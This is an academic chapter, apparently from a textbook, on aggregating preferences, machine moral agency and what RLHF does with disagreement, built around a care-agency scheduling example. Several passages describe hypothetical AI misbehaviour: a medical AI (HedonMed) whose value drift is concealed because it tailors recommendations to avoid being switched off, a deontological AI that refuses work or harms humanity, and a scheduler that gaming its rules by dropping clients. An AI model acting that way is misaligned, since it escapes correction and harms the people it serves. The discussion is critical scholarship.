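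If all sixty townspeople lie, suburban residents who expect this can respond by ranking R first. R then gets 140 points and beats P. The suburban residents prefer this, since they gain 1.5 points under R and only one under P. But the agency would end up with R, although 90 of its 100 clients prefer Q, and the townspeople would gain one point each instead of the two they would have gained by being honest.

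Rules that use welfare numbers are also easy to manipulate. Under the sum, villagers could defeat P by each claiming to lose slightly more than nine points instead of six. Maximin is even more vulnerable, because a single person can decide the result. If everyone starts at 10, one townsperson who claims to be at level 3 under P, 2 under Q and 1 under R would count as the worst-off person under every policy, so maximin would pick P.

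A rule is *strategyproof* if nobody, acting alone, can ever get a result they prefer by misreporting their preferences. No single townsperson could overturn Q's ten-point lead under the Borda count, but in closer contests one person can. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example with fifteen voters in which one voter moves the leading option to the bottom of her ranking and her second choice to the top, and so gets her second choice instead of her third.

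Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that this problem is nearly unavoidable. Their theorem covers rules that accept every possible combination of rankings, choose exactly one winner without using chance, and allow at least three options to win. Any such rule is either a dictatorship, in which one person's favourite always wins, or open to manipulation in some cases.

Majority voting is strategyproof if there are only two options or if rankings are single-peaked. If the agency accepted only rankings that fit the line P, Q, R and chose the median person's favourite, nobody could gain by lying. However, P would win, so preventing lying in this way would leave the villagers worse off.

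Another response is to accept some risk of manipulation. To profit from lying, a voter needs to know a lot about how others will vote, and under some rules the best lie is very hard to compute. An and Du point out that impossibility theorems generally describe the worst case, while a rule may work well on the preferences people actually have. Researchers who train neural networks to act as allocation rules therefore measure *regret*, the most that a person could gain by misreporting their preferences while everyone else's reports stay the same. A strategyproof rule has zero regret, and training can push regret towards zero. However, a program has to search for the most profitable lie to measure regret, and it underestimates regret if it misses that lie.

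Designers can also draw one person at random and follow that person's preferences, a rule called *random dictatorship*. It is strategyproof because a person's answer matters only if she is drawn, and then answering truthfully serves her best. According to Wojtowicz and colleagues, earlier theorists showed that random dictatorship is the only strategyproof rule when people may have any preferences. In the setting that Wojtowicz and colleagues study, where utilities are weighted sums of an option's features, other strategyproof rules also exist.

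If each recipient is equally likely to be chosen to decide, random dictatorship would pick P 60% of the time, Q 30% and R 10%. The expected total gain is 191.5 points, between Q's 180 and P's 210. Each villager's expected loss is 3.5 points.

The rule ignores how strongly people feel. Suppose each villager lost 60 points under P instead of 6. P would then lower the total by 330 points, but the townspeople would still prefer it, and the draw would still pick it 60% of the time. The expected result for all hundred people would be a loss of 132.5 points, whereas choosing Q would gain 180. Wojtowicz and colleagues proved that there is no limit to how badly random dictatorship can do compared with the best possible total. The worst cases arise when a small group cares intensely about something and a large majority mildly prefers the opposite. They did not find this pattern in their four datasets,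 which covered kidney allocation, food donations, chatbot answers and dilemmas for self-driving cars. In those datasets, the rule lost only a limited share of the best total.

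## Whether moral rules for persons apply to a system that is not one

Aggregation rules compare outcomes regardless of who brings them about, but in ordinary morality it matters who does. People may not harm someone to help others, even if the others gain more than the victim loses. For example, a surgeon may not kill a patient to give his organs to three people who need them. People may also favour themselves and those close to them, so a father may pay for his daughter's wedding even though the money would do more good as famine relief.

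The care agency's scheduler has no duties in the usual sense, no life of its own and nobody close to it. If the ban on harming binds only agents who can have duties, it does not stop the scheduler from taking six points from each villager. If people may do less than the best only because they have their own lives to lead, the scheduler has no such permission. If both conditions hold, the scheduler could be required to follow P, which has the highest total. Charisi, Dennis and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems*, observe that philosophers have built their theories for a human decision-maker, and ask what happens to each theory when a machine decides instead.

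### Doing harm and allowing it

The *doing/allowing distinction* is the view that causing a harm is worse than failing to prevent an equal one. It explains why the surgeon may not take the organs, while a rescuer who can reach either one drowning swimmer or three others may let the one drown. Many people also think it is worse to use someone as a means than to harm him as a side effect. In the *trolley problem*, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people. Many people think a bystander may turn it onto a side track where it will kill one person, but may not push a man off a footbridge so that his body stops it.

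P resembles the side track case more than the footbridge case. The agency gets the extra hours in town by cutting the village drives, and it would have at least as many extra hours if the villagers had moved away, so it is not using the villagers to achieve anything.

It is less clear that P does harm. A neighbour who does your shopping for a year and then stops has not harmed you. The agency could describe P in the same way, unless the villagers have a contract or turned down another provider because of the agency's promises. In either case, the agency would be taking away something they were entitled to. The distinction therefore depends on what the villagers are entitled to expect, as the choice of baseline did.

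The distinction between doing harm and allowing it is harder to apply to software. A person can usually do nothing, and we say she allows a harm if it would have happened anyway. The scheduler has to produce a full set of rounds every night, so choosing P, Q or R is equally an act. Its designers have to decide whether "doing nothing" means repeating yesterday's rounds or sending out no carers. The science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov dropped the distinction from his first law of robotics, which forbids a robot to injure people or to let them come to harm by failing to act. Read broadly, that law would rule out all three policies, because each leaves some group worse off than another policy would.

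### Rights without a wrongdoer

On most accounts, your right not to be harmed corresponds to other people's duty not to harm you, and someone violates the right by breaching the duty. Only agents who can understand a duty and control their actions can have one, which is why we don't accuse toddlers or tigers of violating rights. An AI system can choose its own actions but cannot have duties. If it injures a woman even though everyone who built and ran it took proper care, it is unclear who violated her right.

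The villagers would lose the same visits whether a planner or a program cut them, and it would be odd if only the planner's decision gave them grounds for complaint. If we treated harm from a program's decision as bad luck, like a lightning strike, its victims would have no claim against anyone. A company could then avoid such claims by automating decisions that would be wrong if a person made them.

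The philosopher Judith Thomson argued in *The Realm of Rights* (1990) that something can violate a right without being a moral agent. A person it injured would then have a stronger claim to compensation than a victim of lightning. Jeff McMahan objected that no moral constraint applies to a falling boulder or a charging tiger, so neither can violate a right. Applying Thomson's view to software but not boulders requires a kind of agent that can breach duties it could never have understood. The law can require compensation without relying on such an agent. In many countries, a tiger's keeper must pay for the injuries the tiger causes even if he was careful, and no court has to decide whether the tiger did wrong.

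Designers could also build a system to act as though it had duties. In a thought experiment by the philosopher John Searle, a man in a room follows a rulebook to answer questions in Chinese, a language he does not understand. A system with a good enough moral rulebook might likewise reach the right verdicts without understanding why they are right. Critics think such a system would lack important capacities of a moral agent, who notices when a fact matters morally, can reason about cases nobody prepared her for, and cares about getting the answer right. She should also be troubled by overriding someone's rights. Most people would not accept a criminal judge who lacked these capacities, however sensible his sentences, though they do not mind if a machine that sorts recycling lacks them.

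This criticism combines two complaints. The first is that a rulebook will fail in unfamiliar cases, which better systems could fix. The second is that the villagers deserve a decision by someone capable of regretting it. A better system would not resolve that complaint, but a planner who studies P before approving it might, if she has the power to refuse. Australia's assessors could not change a result from the funding tool, even if they regretted it.

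Brey (2014), in *From Moral Agents to Moral Factors*, defends the standard account, on which a moral agent can reason and act with reference to right and wrong, is expected by others to behave morally, and is responsible for what it does. The sociologist Bruno Latour had counted ordinary objects such as speed bumps as moral agents because they enforce rules, as police officers do. Brey thinks this hides the difference between a speed bump and an officer, who can deliberate and take the blame. He calls such objects *moral factors* because they affect how people behave and what happens to them. For example, a computer network that gives extra bandwidth to random users is less just than one that treats everyone alike. In these terms, we can call P's effects unjust without blaming the scheduler. Charisi and colleagues are less sure of the boundary and treat moral agency as a matter of degree.

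### What the ban on harming rests on

Suppose a robot, rather than a person, is deciding whether to push the man off the footbridge. If pushing him is wrong because it would damage the pusher's integrity, the objection doesn't apply to a robot, which has no integrity to lose. But if it is wrong because the man has a claim not to have others use his body to stop the trolley, that claim is just as strong against a robot.

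Part of ordinary morality seems to concern the agent. Many people think you may not kill one person even to stop somebody else from murdering two. If only victims' claims mattered, one violated claim would seem better than two. Defenders of the victim-based view reply that a claim limits what anyone may do to you, but doesn't require others to minimise violations. This reply is fair, and it works whatever kind of agent is acting.

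Even if integrity were the whole explanation for the ban on pushing the man off the bridge, the ban would still apply to the robot's designer, though not to the robot. A person who may not push the man may not hire someone else to do it, and building a machine to do it is no better.

Unlike a bystander, a designer chooses a policy in advance for cases she will never see. Suppose six people use a rail line, and in any emergency one of them is on the bridge and the other five are on the track. Each is equally likely to be the one on the bridge. If the robot never pushes that person, each of the six has a five in six chance of dying. If it does push, the chance is one in six, so all six are safer. The philosopher C. F. Unruh has defended the principle that if an action raises nobody's risk of harm in advance, the reason against doing harm is no stronger than the reason against allowing it. By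 that test, the designer may install the robot that pushes. The person who ends up on the bridge can still object that he never agreed to the gamble.

The villagers have a better objection because the planners can identify them before choosing. If today's service would otherwise continue, P raises each villager's chance of losing six points from zero to certainty, so the argument about risk does not support P. A ban based on victims' claims would cover what the scheduler does, and a ban based on integrity would cover the planners who install it. Replacing a human planner with software therefore changes little, and the important question is still whether the villagers were entitled to their visits.

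A ban on using people as means also depends on why the agent acts. Bombing an arms factory knowing that some civilians nearby will die differs from bombing civilians to spread terror, even if the same number die. When an autonomous weapon destroys a factory and kills civilians, its operators may be unable to find out which it was aiming at. The scheduler could raise the same problem on a smaller scale. If it learned its objective from satisfaction scores, it might cut village visits to save driving, or because villagers complain more and dropping them raises the average score. The rounds would be identical in either case. Designers can avoid relying on motives by setting a harm floor or writing other rules about what happens to people, such as never cancelling a visit at which a client takes medicine.

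### Whether a machine may do less than the best

People often have an excuse for doing less good than they could, such as haste, ignorance or fatigue. *Do Machines Have Prima Facie Duties?*, a paper about robots that care for patients, argues that people need everyday moral rules because of such limits. It draws on the philosopher R. M. Hare, who thought that the right action is the one with the best consequences, but people who lack the time and information to identify it should follow rules of thumb. A machine that could identify it would need those rules only as a stopgap. It might eventually have a single duty, to "satisfice" expected welfare, which means choosing an option whose expected welfare is good enough.

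One of the two robots the paper contrasts is EthEl, a prototype built by Michael Anderson and Susan Leigh Anderson that reminds a patient to take her medicine. It follows what the philosopher W. D. Ross called *prima facie duties*, each of which holds unless a weightier one overrides it. EthEl scores each action from −2 to +2 for avoiding harm, doing good and respecting the patient's autonomy, then adds up the scores. If the patient misses a dose that can safely wait, a reminder after an hour scores −1 in total, because it slightly disrespects her autonomy, and silence scores +2. As the danger grows, the reminder's total rises to +3 and EthEl reminds her. The Andersons took the starting scores from experts in medical ethics. The experts all agreed on only four of 18 cases, or eight if each case's mirror image is included, and the program generalised from those.

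The other robot, HedonMed, is imaginary. It treats autonomy as one part of a patient's welfare, and unlike EthEl, which would never override a fully autonomous refusal, it would do so on rare occasions for the sake of her overall welfare.

Speed alone is a weak reason to drop the rules. The care agency's scheduler might compare a million sets of rounds overnight, but it has no more information than its planners do about what a missed visit means to a particular villager. HedonMed, by contrast, is supposed to have all the relevant information about a patient's body and mind, which no care agency has.

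The paper also treats people's tendency to favour those nearest to them as a bias that machines lack. Ordinary morality permits some of this favouritism, so the father who pays for the wedding has not made a mistake. If he is permitted to do so because he has his own life to lead, a machine does not have the same permission, but it may still have to respect the permissions of the people it works for.

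It is also unclear what the single duty would require. Under the paper's standard, a choice is good enough if it makes some people happier without making anyone unhappy. Compared with today's service, P fails that test, while Q and R pass. But the paper also says agents should prefer whatever has the best overall consequences, and it ends by giving machines a duty to produce the greatest good, which would mean P. Designers could therefore build a machine that is required to choose P or one that is forbidden to, depending on which statement they followed.

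HedonMed would start out agreeing with doctors and might move away from them as it learned more, but it would not recommend anything so shocking that people would switch it off. The paper presents this restraint as a safeguard. However, a hospital would see only the recommendations that HedonMed expected it to tolerate, so it could not tell how far HedonMed's idea of a patient's good had moved from the hospital's.

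### Acting for other people

An agent can be partial without having a life of its own. A lawyer favours her client over the other side because she acts for him, whether or not she likes him. Likewise, an AI assistant that works for one elderly woman may ask for the nine o'clock visit without checking whether a neighbour needs it more, because the woman would be allowed to do the same herself. But nobody can pass on a permission they do not have, so if she may not lie to get the visit, the assistant may not either.

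Some moral permissions that people have do not transfer to AI systems. A driver may morally refuse to die to save five strangers. But a government that approves software for millions of cars has to value every citizen's life equally, so it may have reason to forbid a car to protect its passenger at the cost of five other lives. The car would then lack a permission that its passenger has. Excuses do not transfer either. A frightened soldier who shoots a civilian in the dark may deserve little blame, but a weapon feels no fear, and its designers should not build it to commit acts that only fear would excuse.

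Moral conclusions about machines may differ from those about people because the same principles apply to different facts. This explanation is simpler than a separate morality for machines, with one set of rules for cars and another for weapons. Governments had to be impartial before anyone built a self-driving car, and an excuse has never made a wrong act right.

People's expectations also depend on the role a machine fills. In *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2025) ask whether the norms of relationships such as caregiver and patient should carry over when an AI system takes one side. They imagine a chatbot that refuses to discuss a user's loneliness, which seems reasonable for a maths tutor but looks like a fault in a mental health app. Machines do not get tired and probably have no conscious experience, so some norms that protect human carers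 have no purpose when applied to machines. The system's provider also shapes the relationship. A client might think a companion robot is on her side, as a friend would be, when its provider designed it to share the agency's time fairly among everyone.

Neither the agency nor its scheduler has a family or free time to protect, but the carers do. Q keeps them on the long village drives that P would cut, and they have no duty to give up their evenings to raise other people's welfare. The scheduler's designers can account for this by entering the carers' hours as limits.

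### Designers, companies and redress

Even if a machine has no duties, the people who design and use it still do. Charisi and colleagues point out that a person can have her own motive for behaving ethically, whereas a machine's motive comes from its designers, users and regulators, who all need to be able to check what it does. They also warn that a machine can't use general principles until someone turns them into an algorithm. In one system they describe, designers rank principles such as "do no harm" and "do not damage property", and the program picks the action that is least unethical by that ranking. But something outside the program has to identify which actions break which principles. If the care agency used this system, someone would still have to decide whether P counts as harm.

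Designers also work on a different scale from the people their systems replace. A carer who skips a check that matters once in 10,000 visits may never see the consequences. A designer who builds the same shortcut into software that plans a million visits should expect about a hundred cases of harm. The risk on each visit is the same, but the designer cannot claim that the harm was unexpected.

A company has no conscience, body, family or feelings, but it has duties and people can sue it. Hardly anyone thinks a company may injure people in ways that its managers may not. This counts against the idea that constraints on harming stop applying when the agent is not a person. The comparison with an AI system is limited, however, because software, unlike a company, can act without people who could object to each decision, and it cannot pay damages.

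Sometimes nobody behind the system will be at fault. The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued that autonomous weapons create this gap in responsibility, and a common argument for banning them is that nobody could be held responsible for what they do. The gap matters most for punishment, because punishment requires blame and compensation does not. A public fund could compensate the people harmed, or the people who use a system could accept liability in advance, perhaps because they benefit from it.

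It would be wrong to prefer more injuries just because someone could answer for them. Suppose human planners' mistakes injure ten clients a year and an AI scheduler's mistakes injure four. Most clients would have reason to choose the scheduler, even if the ten would get damages and an apology and the four would get only damages. But the four may be people the planners would never have overlooked, such as villagers they knew personally. The lower total does not justify their injuries to them, so the agency should arrange compensation before it switches the system on.

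### Moral rules that do not make a system safe

In *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence*, D'Alessandro (2024) argues that strict rules against harming may not make a powerful AI system safe. *Deontology* is a family of moral theories that require or forbid kinds of action for reasons other than how good the results are. For D'Alessandro, an AI is morally aligned if it can judge nearly any action by plausible moral rules and is largely guided by them, and it is safe if it does not unduly harm or endanger people. He concentrates on catastrophes such as human extinction, and argues that when safety and moral alignment conflict over risks of that size, safety should come first, because extinction is irreversible and nobody can be certain that an AI is following the correct moral rules.

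Moderate deontologists accept a strong harm-benefit asymmetry. They think it is wrong to kill one person to save another, but that it may be right to kill one to save a million. D'Alessandro shows how this can lead to the conclusion that having children is wrong. Parents create someone who will have both pains and pleasures. If causing harm is wrong unless the benefits are dramatically greater, and the good in a typical life is not dramatically greater than the bad, parents should not create that life. The conclusion depends on how much more harm counts than benefit. At a weight of 1.5, where the care agency's choice changes from P to Q, a life would need only one and a half times as much good as bad, but at a weight of 100, few lives would have enough good to justify creating them.

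The *paralysis argument* (2021), by the philosophers Andreas Mogensen and William MacAskill, goes further by adding the doing/allowing distinction. Even driving to the shops can slightly change when other people conceive children, and therefore which people come to exist. The driver then helps to cause everything those people and their descendants will suffer. She also helps to cause their pleasures, but these are unlikely to be vastly greater. If she stays at home, other people will suffer instead, but she will only have allowed it. It follows that she should do as little as possible. Mogensen and MacAskill meant this as a challenge to deontologists, not as a recommendation to stay at home. D'Alessandro thinks Unruh's principle is the right answer. Under this principle, if driving to the shops raises nobody's risk in advance, the harms it leads to count no more heavily than harms the driver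 merely allows.

A scheduler that gave losses enough weight would have a mild form of the same problem. Almost any new set of rounds moves somebody's visit to a worse time, so the scheduler would keep repeating the old rounds.

An AI that thought it wrong to help create people might refuse to take part, or switch itself off. D’Alessandro thinks its owners would probably replace it if it kept refusing, and that it might act to prevent wrongs it expected to commit later. If it expected people to make it help create 10²³ more people, and it aimed to commit as few wrongs as possible over time, it might kill or disable everyone alive now. An AI that refused to commit any wrong, even to prevent later ones, could still try to persuade humanity to stop having children, and a sufficiently persuasive system might succeed.

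Something similar could happen on a small scale at the care agency. A scheduler that counted every missed visit as its own wrong might avoid missing visits to the villagers by dropping them from the client list.

*Contractualism*, in the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's version, holds that an act is wrong if it breaks principles that nobody could reasonably reject. Almost everyone would reject a principle requiring extinction, which makes contractualism seem safer, but an AI certain of its own principles might dismiss those rejections as unreasonable. Some philosophers also argue that having a child imposes serious harms on someone who could not consent to them. D'Alessandro also cites the philosopher Elizabeth Finneron-Burns, who found no obvious contractualist objection to extinction if people chose it voluntarily.

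*Non-aggregative* theories, associated with the philosopher John Taurek, hold that a million deaths are no worse than one, because nobody suffers more than their own death. To choose between saving a few people and saving many, some of these theorists would toss a fair coin, and others would weight the coin by the number of people in each group. If the choice were between losing everybody and losing half of humanity, the weighted coin would still leave a one-in-three chance of extinction. *Libertarian* theories, which start from self-ownership, may avoid some of these problems, because creating a child does not obviously violate anyone's self-ownership. D'Alessandro doubts that theories that protect personal freedom so strongly could justify stopping people from building deadly viruses in their garages.

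Designers might try to repair any of these theories by adding absolute bans on unsafe actions. Almost every action has some tiny chance of causing serious harm, so a ban on all such risks would leave the system unable to act. A ban only on risks above a chosen threshold would let it act, but if every option exceeded the threshold, the ban alone would not make it prefer a thousand deaths to extinction. Designers could instead give harms only twice the weight of benefits, but the lower they set the weight, the more the system would pursue the best overall results and the less it would resemble deontology.

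The argument is most convincing for a system that follows one theory to its conclusions with complete confidence. People who discover that their theory favours extinction usually decide that the theory is wrong. D'Alessandro replies that common sense, doubt and social pressure restrain people, but that we cannot rely on them to restrain an AI. This is a serious worry about a system built around a formula. Language models, however, learn from human writing and may absorb some common sense along with any theory, so researchers need to test how far these models would follow a theory. D'Alessandro claims only that many forms of moral alignment carry such risks.

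### Training a model on rival moral theories

In *Emergent Alignment and the Projectability of Ethical Personas*, Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained versions of Mistral 7B, a small language model from 2023, on four constitutions. The consequentialist constitution was based on judging actions by their results, the deontological one on Kant's ethics, and the virtue one on qualities such as honesty and justice. The "subordinate" constitution described an agent that takes its goals from humans and accepts their authority.

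The researchers started with a version trained only to be helpful, which gave unsafe answers more than 90% of the time. For each constitution, a much larger model criticised and rewrote answers to harmful requests. The researchers then trained the small model on 500 of the rewritten answers and 500 ordinary helpful ones. "Broad" versions learned from many kinds of harmful request, while "narrow" versions learned from requests about only harassment or only illegal acts.

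Every version became much safer, even on kinds of request missing from its training. The weakest narrow model still gave harmful answers about 56 percentage points less often than the original. Among the broad models, the virtue model was the safest, the consequentialist and deontological models were about equal, and the subordinate model was the least safe. The order was different among the models trained only on harassment, where the consequentialist model was the safest overall. On misinformation, the broad consequentialist, deontological and virtue models did equally well, but the narrow consequentialist model did worse than the narrow deontological and virtue models.

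These results might mean only that each constitution made the model more cautious. To check, the researchers asked the models whether they would endorse 360 statements, divided equally among the four outlooks. The researchers then ranked each model's agreement with its own outlook twice, once against its agreement with the other outlooks and once against the other models' agreement with that outlook. The two ranks add up to a score from 2 to 8.

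| Constitution | Broad training | Narrow training |
|---|---|---|
| Virtue | 8 | 8 |
| Consequentialist | 8 | 7 |
| Deontological | 6 | 8 |
| Subordinate | 4 | 5 |

The consequentialist and deontological models moved in opposite directions, each towards its own theory. The virtue model's top score is less informative, because the original model already tended to agree with the statements behind that score. The broad subordinate model scored low mainly because it often hedged, and it openly disagreed with only 5% of the statements about deferring to authority.

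A few hundred examples were therefore enough to make a small model produce answers that endorse a particular moral theory. This is weak evidence about what the model would do when theories conflict, because all four constitutions lead a model to refuse most requests in the safety test. The theories can conflict over the care agency's choice, since a consequentialist could defend P for its total and a deontologist could reject it for what it takes from the villagers. To test whether a model judges machines and people by different standards, researchers would need to give it that choice twice, once with a human planner in charge and once with the scheduler.

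## What training on human preferences does with disagreement

When people disagree about which outputs are better, standard RLHF combines their conflicting comparisons into one score per output. Under ideal conditions, the rule it uses is the Borda count. Developers may therefore adopt a rule for settling disagreement while thinking they are only measuring what people want, whereas developers who train a model on a constitution choose a moral outlook openly.

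### From comparisons to scores

Let r(x) be the score that a reward model gives output x. Developers usually link scores to comparisons with the Bradley–Terry model introduced earlier, written here in terms of scores:

chance that a person prefers x to y = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(r(y) − r(x)))

An output's chance of being preferred over another depends only on the difference between their scores. If the scores are equal, each output has a 50% chance. A lead of one point raises the chance to 73%, and a lead of three points raises it to 95%.

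Training looks for the scores that make people's recorded answers as likely as possible. Each comparison adds a penalty, called the *loss*:

loss = log(1 + e^(r(loser) − r(winner)))

The loss is close to zero when the winner scores far above the loser, and it keeps growing the further the loser scores above the winner. Training adjusts the reward model to minimize the total loss over all comparisons.

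If everybody had the same tastes and answered a little erratically, this method would recover those tastes. But the formula has no term for who answered. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term *hidden context* for anything that affects people's answers but is not an input to the reward model, such as a labeller's identity or the instructions she worked from.

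### Why the scores follow the Borda count

The proof assumes unlimited comparisons and no limits on the score each output can get. It defines an output's Borda score as the chance that a randomly drawn person prefers it to an output drawn at random from the same list, counting a comparison of an output with itself as a tie. These scores put outputs in the same order as awarding points for their places in people's rankings.

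1. With unlimited data, the average loss depends only on how often each output is compared and on what share of people prefer x to y, for every pair.
2. At the lowest possible loss, a tiny change in one score makes no difference to the total. Raising r(x) slightly changes the loss in proportion to the gap between how often the model predicts x will win and how often x really wins, averaged over its opponents. That gap must therefore be zero, so each output's predicted average win rate equals its Borda score.
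3. An output with score t has a predicted average win rate equal to the average of 1 ÷ (1 + e^(r(y) − t)) over all outputs y. Every term in this average rises with t, so a higher score always means a higher predicted win rate.
4. Since the predicted win rate equals the Borda score, one output has a higher score than another exactly when it has a higher Borda score.

If one output wins every comparison, raising its score always lowers the loss, so the loss has no minimum. Siththaranjan and colleagues add a small penalty for large scores, and the theorem still holds. Halpern and colleagues trace the equality in step 2 to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo on ranking players in tournaments.

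If the care agency asks its clients about all three pairs of policies equally often, the best-fitting scores are about 1.17 for Q, 1.03 for P and 0 for R.

| Comparison | Clients who prefer the first policy | Reward model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| P or Q | 60% | 46% |
| P or R | 60% | 74% |
| Q or R | 90% | 76% |

The model correctly predicts only each policy's overall win rate, which is 60% for P, 65% for Q and 25% for R. Its prediction for every individual pair is wrong, and for P and Q it predicts that Q wins most comparisons when P does. If the agency had asked only about P and Q, the model would have scored P higher, so the choice of questions determines which policy the model scores highest.

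### What the Borda count favours and what it ignores

The rule favors broad acceptability, which is why Q wins with only thirty first places. Halpern and colleagues describe the typical winner as a compromise that no group strongly objects to, and note the usual criticism that bland answers beat distinctive ones that some people love and others dislike. Many people might want such compromises from a chatbot that answers questions about politics.

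The rule doesn't account for how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that an output's Borda score is its average percentile across everyone's rankings. A villager ranks Q second and P third, and this affects the scores in the same way whether she would lose six points of welfare or sixty by moving from Q to P.

They illustrate this with an imaginary chatbot that helps school students apply to college. Its developers ask users whether they want to read about the Pell Grant, US government aid for students from low-income families. In the example, 80% of users come from richer families and lose one point of welfare by reading something irrelevant, while the other 20% gain twenty points because they learn how to pay for college. Including the information raises average welfare by 3.2 points, but 80% of users prefer an answer without it, so the reward model learns to favor answers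 that leave it out.

Giving strong preferences their full weight also has dangers. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn against a system that caters to whoever has the most extreme views. A fanatic may strongly prefer an outcome without having a great need for it.

The second stage of RLHF can magnify a small difference in scores. Developers usually reward the language model for high scores and penalise it for moving away from its original behaviour. In the ideal case, the result is:

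new chance of an output ∝ original chance × e^(s × score)

The number s sets how hard training pushes towards high scores. If a model starts out equally likely to recommend P and Q, after training it recommends Q 1.16 times as often as P when s is 1, about four times as often when s is 10, and about 79 times as often when s is 30. At 30, the model almost never recommends P, even though the scores differ by only 0.15 and that gap came from a fairly even split among clients.

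### Taking the majority's answer first

Developers sometimes collect several people's answers to each comparison and keep only the majority answer, treating the rest as errors. Halpern and colleagues report that developers of many prominent systems do this. Discarding the minority answers changes the aggregation rule to the *Copeland rule*, which ranks options by how many head-to-head majority votes they win.

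This follows from the proof above. If 60% of people prefer one output to another, the first wins every comparison between them in the cleaned data. An output's average win rate is therefore the share of opponents it beats by a majority, and the reward model ranks outputs by that share.

In the cleaned data, P beats both other policies and Q beats only R, so P ranks first and Q second. In the original data, Q ranked first. Each villager loses six points because someone chose to discard minority answers before training.

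### Near-duplicate answers

Earlier, adding R to the ballot changed the Borda winner. Adding near-copies of an option can also change it. Language models often give the same answer in several wordings. Suppose the agency asks a model to describe possible policies, and it returns P, R and three slightly different versions of Q. Clients split evenly between the versions.

P still wins 60% of its comparisons. Each version of Q now wins 40% against P, 90% against R and 50% against each of its two near-copies, for an average of 57.5%. P now ranks first, although nobody's preferences have changed. Three versions of R would instead have raised Q's average to 77.5%.

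Developers can delete exact copies, but paraphrases are harder to identify. Halpern and colleagues propose weighting each answer by how much of the space of possible answers lies closer to it than to any other candidate. Near-copies then share roughly the weight one of them would have had alone. Somebody still has to define the distance between answers, and two policies that look almost identical to a townsperson may differ by one visit that a villager needs.

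### Reward models that cannot fit every score

The Borda theorem assumes that training can set each output's score separately. Real reward models calculate all scores from shared parameters, which lets them score outputs outside the training data. Sharing parameters can break even the weakest guarantee, that if everyone prefers one output to another, it gets the higher score.

*Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) gives an example with one voter and three options. In a numerical version, a client judges timetables by visit time, worth half a point per unit to her, and by seeing the same carer, worth one point per unit. The reward model must also score timetables by a weighted sum of these two features, with weights whose squares sum to 1.

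| Timetable | Visit time | Same carer | Value to the client | Learned score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | +1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.998 |
| Y (today's) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Z | −0.1 | +0.1 | 0.05 | −0.094 |

She prefers Z to Y, but the reward model scores Z below Y. Training reduces the loss most by getting the two comparisons with X right by a wide margin. Those comparisons depend almost entirely on visit time, so the model gives it nearly all the weight. Y and Z are so similar that misordering them adds very little to the loss. The result would be the same with a hundred clients who all agreed with her.

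The limit on the weights causes the problem here. Hollender and Kraiczy explain that disagreement between voters can impose a similar limit by itself, because training penalizes a large gap between two scores whenever some people prefer the lower-scoring option. They prove that the failure can also occur with more flexible reward models, including polynomials of any fixed degree and simple neural networks with one hidden layer. If the "voters" are written principles instead of people, an answer that is less helpful and more toxic than another can still get the higher reward.

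These proofs use data constructed to make each kind of model fail, so they do not show how often the failure happens in practice. Hollender and Kraiczy also show that data can prevent the failure for reward models that add up weighted features, in the idealised case where comparisons cover all directions evenly and the two options in every pair are the same distance apart. A developer could try to get closer to that case by collecting more comparisons like Y against Z.

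### How much welfare comparisons can lose

If people always pick the option they prefer, a 50–50 split could mean that nobody cares much, or that half the population cares enormously and the other half hardly at all. No amount of such data can distinguish the two cases. If people answer less predictably when they care less, their answers contain some information about how strongly they feel. The remaining question is how much welfare a method can still lose.

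Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure the loss with a ratio called *distortion*:

distortion = best achievable average utility ÷ average utility the method achieves, for the population where this ratio is worst

A distortion of 1 is perfect, and a distortion of 2 means that people can end up with half the average utility they could have had. Gölz and colleagues put each person's utilities between 0 and 1 and assume that each person follows their own Bradley–Terry model, preferring x to y with probability 1 ÷ (1 + e^(β × (u(y) − u(x)))). The higher β is, the more consistently people choose what is better for them.

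Comparisons lose information about how much people have at stake because the Bradley–Terry curve flattens out. At β = 5, someone with 0.1 at stake picks her preferred option 62% of the time, and someone with 1 at stake picks hers 99% of the time. The second person has ten times as much at stake, but her answers are only about four times as far from an even split. If one of a hundred possible answers is worth 1 to a fifth of the population and nothing to the rest, and the other 99 are each worth 0.1 to the rest and nothing to that fifth, every comparison comes out at about 50–50. The first answer has two and a half times the average utility of any other, but if each person answers only one question, nothing in the data identifies it, so a method that relies on the data can only guess and will usually miss it.

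Gölz and colleagues turn this example into a lower limit that applies to every method when each person makes one comparison:

lowest possible distortion = (β ÷ 2) × (1 + e^(−β)) ÷ (1 − e^(−β))

One alternative to RLHF, *Nash learning from human feedback*, reaches this limit exactly. It uses no scores and instead looks for a model whose outputs people prefer to those of any competing model at least half the time. If nothing restricts how far training can move the language model, RLHF's distortion is at most the square of this limit. The table gives both values for several choices of β.

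| β | How often a person picks an option worth 1 over one worth 0 | Nash learning | Upper limit for RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 2 | 88% | 1.31 | 1.72 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

RLHF's worst case lies between the last two columns. For large β, it is at least about β, which is twice the figure for Nash learning. *Direct preference optimization* (DPO), a popular method that trains the language model on comparisons without a separate reward model, has the same distortion as RLHF in this analysis.

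RLHF does much worse when the language model has to stay close to its original behaviour, as it normally must. Take β = 10 and three answers, a, b and c. Nearly everyone values c at 1, a at 0.1 and b at 0, but two people in 10,000 value b at 1 and both a and c at 0. Almost every comparison in the data includes c. Both a and b nearly always lose to it, but because of those two people, b wins about 2.5 times in 10,000 and a only 2.2, so b gets a higher score than a. This matters if the model almost never gave c before training and must not change much, because it can then only move between a and b. RLHF moves it to b, which has one five-hundredth of the average utility of a.

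In examples of this kind, RLHF's distortion grows exponentially with β. If developers pair outputs in certain lopsided ways, the distortion has no upper limit. Nash learning's distortion stays within the figures in the table in all of these settings. The bad cases for RLHF depend on training comparisons that look very different from the model's own outputs, and Gölz and colleagues leave open how large the distortion can get when the two match. Many developers do collect comparisons of their own model's outputs, so the exponential result may be less relevant to them.

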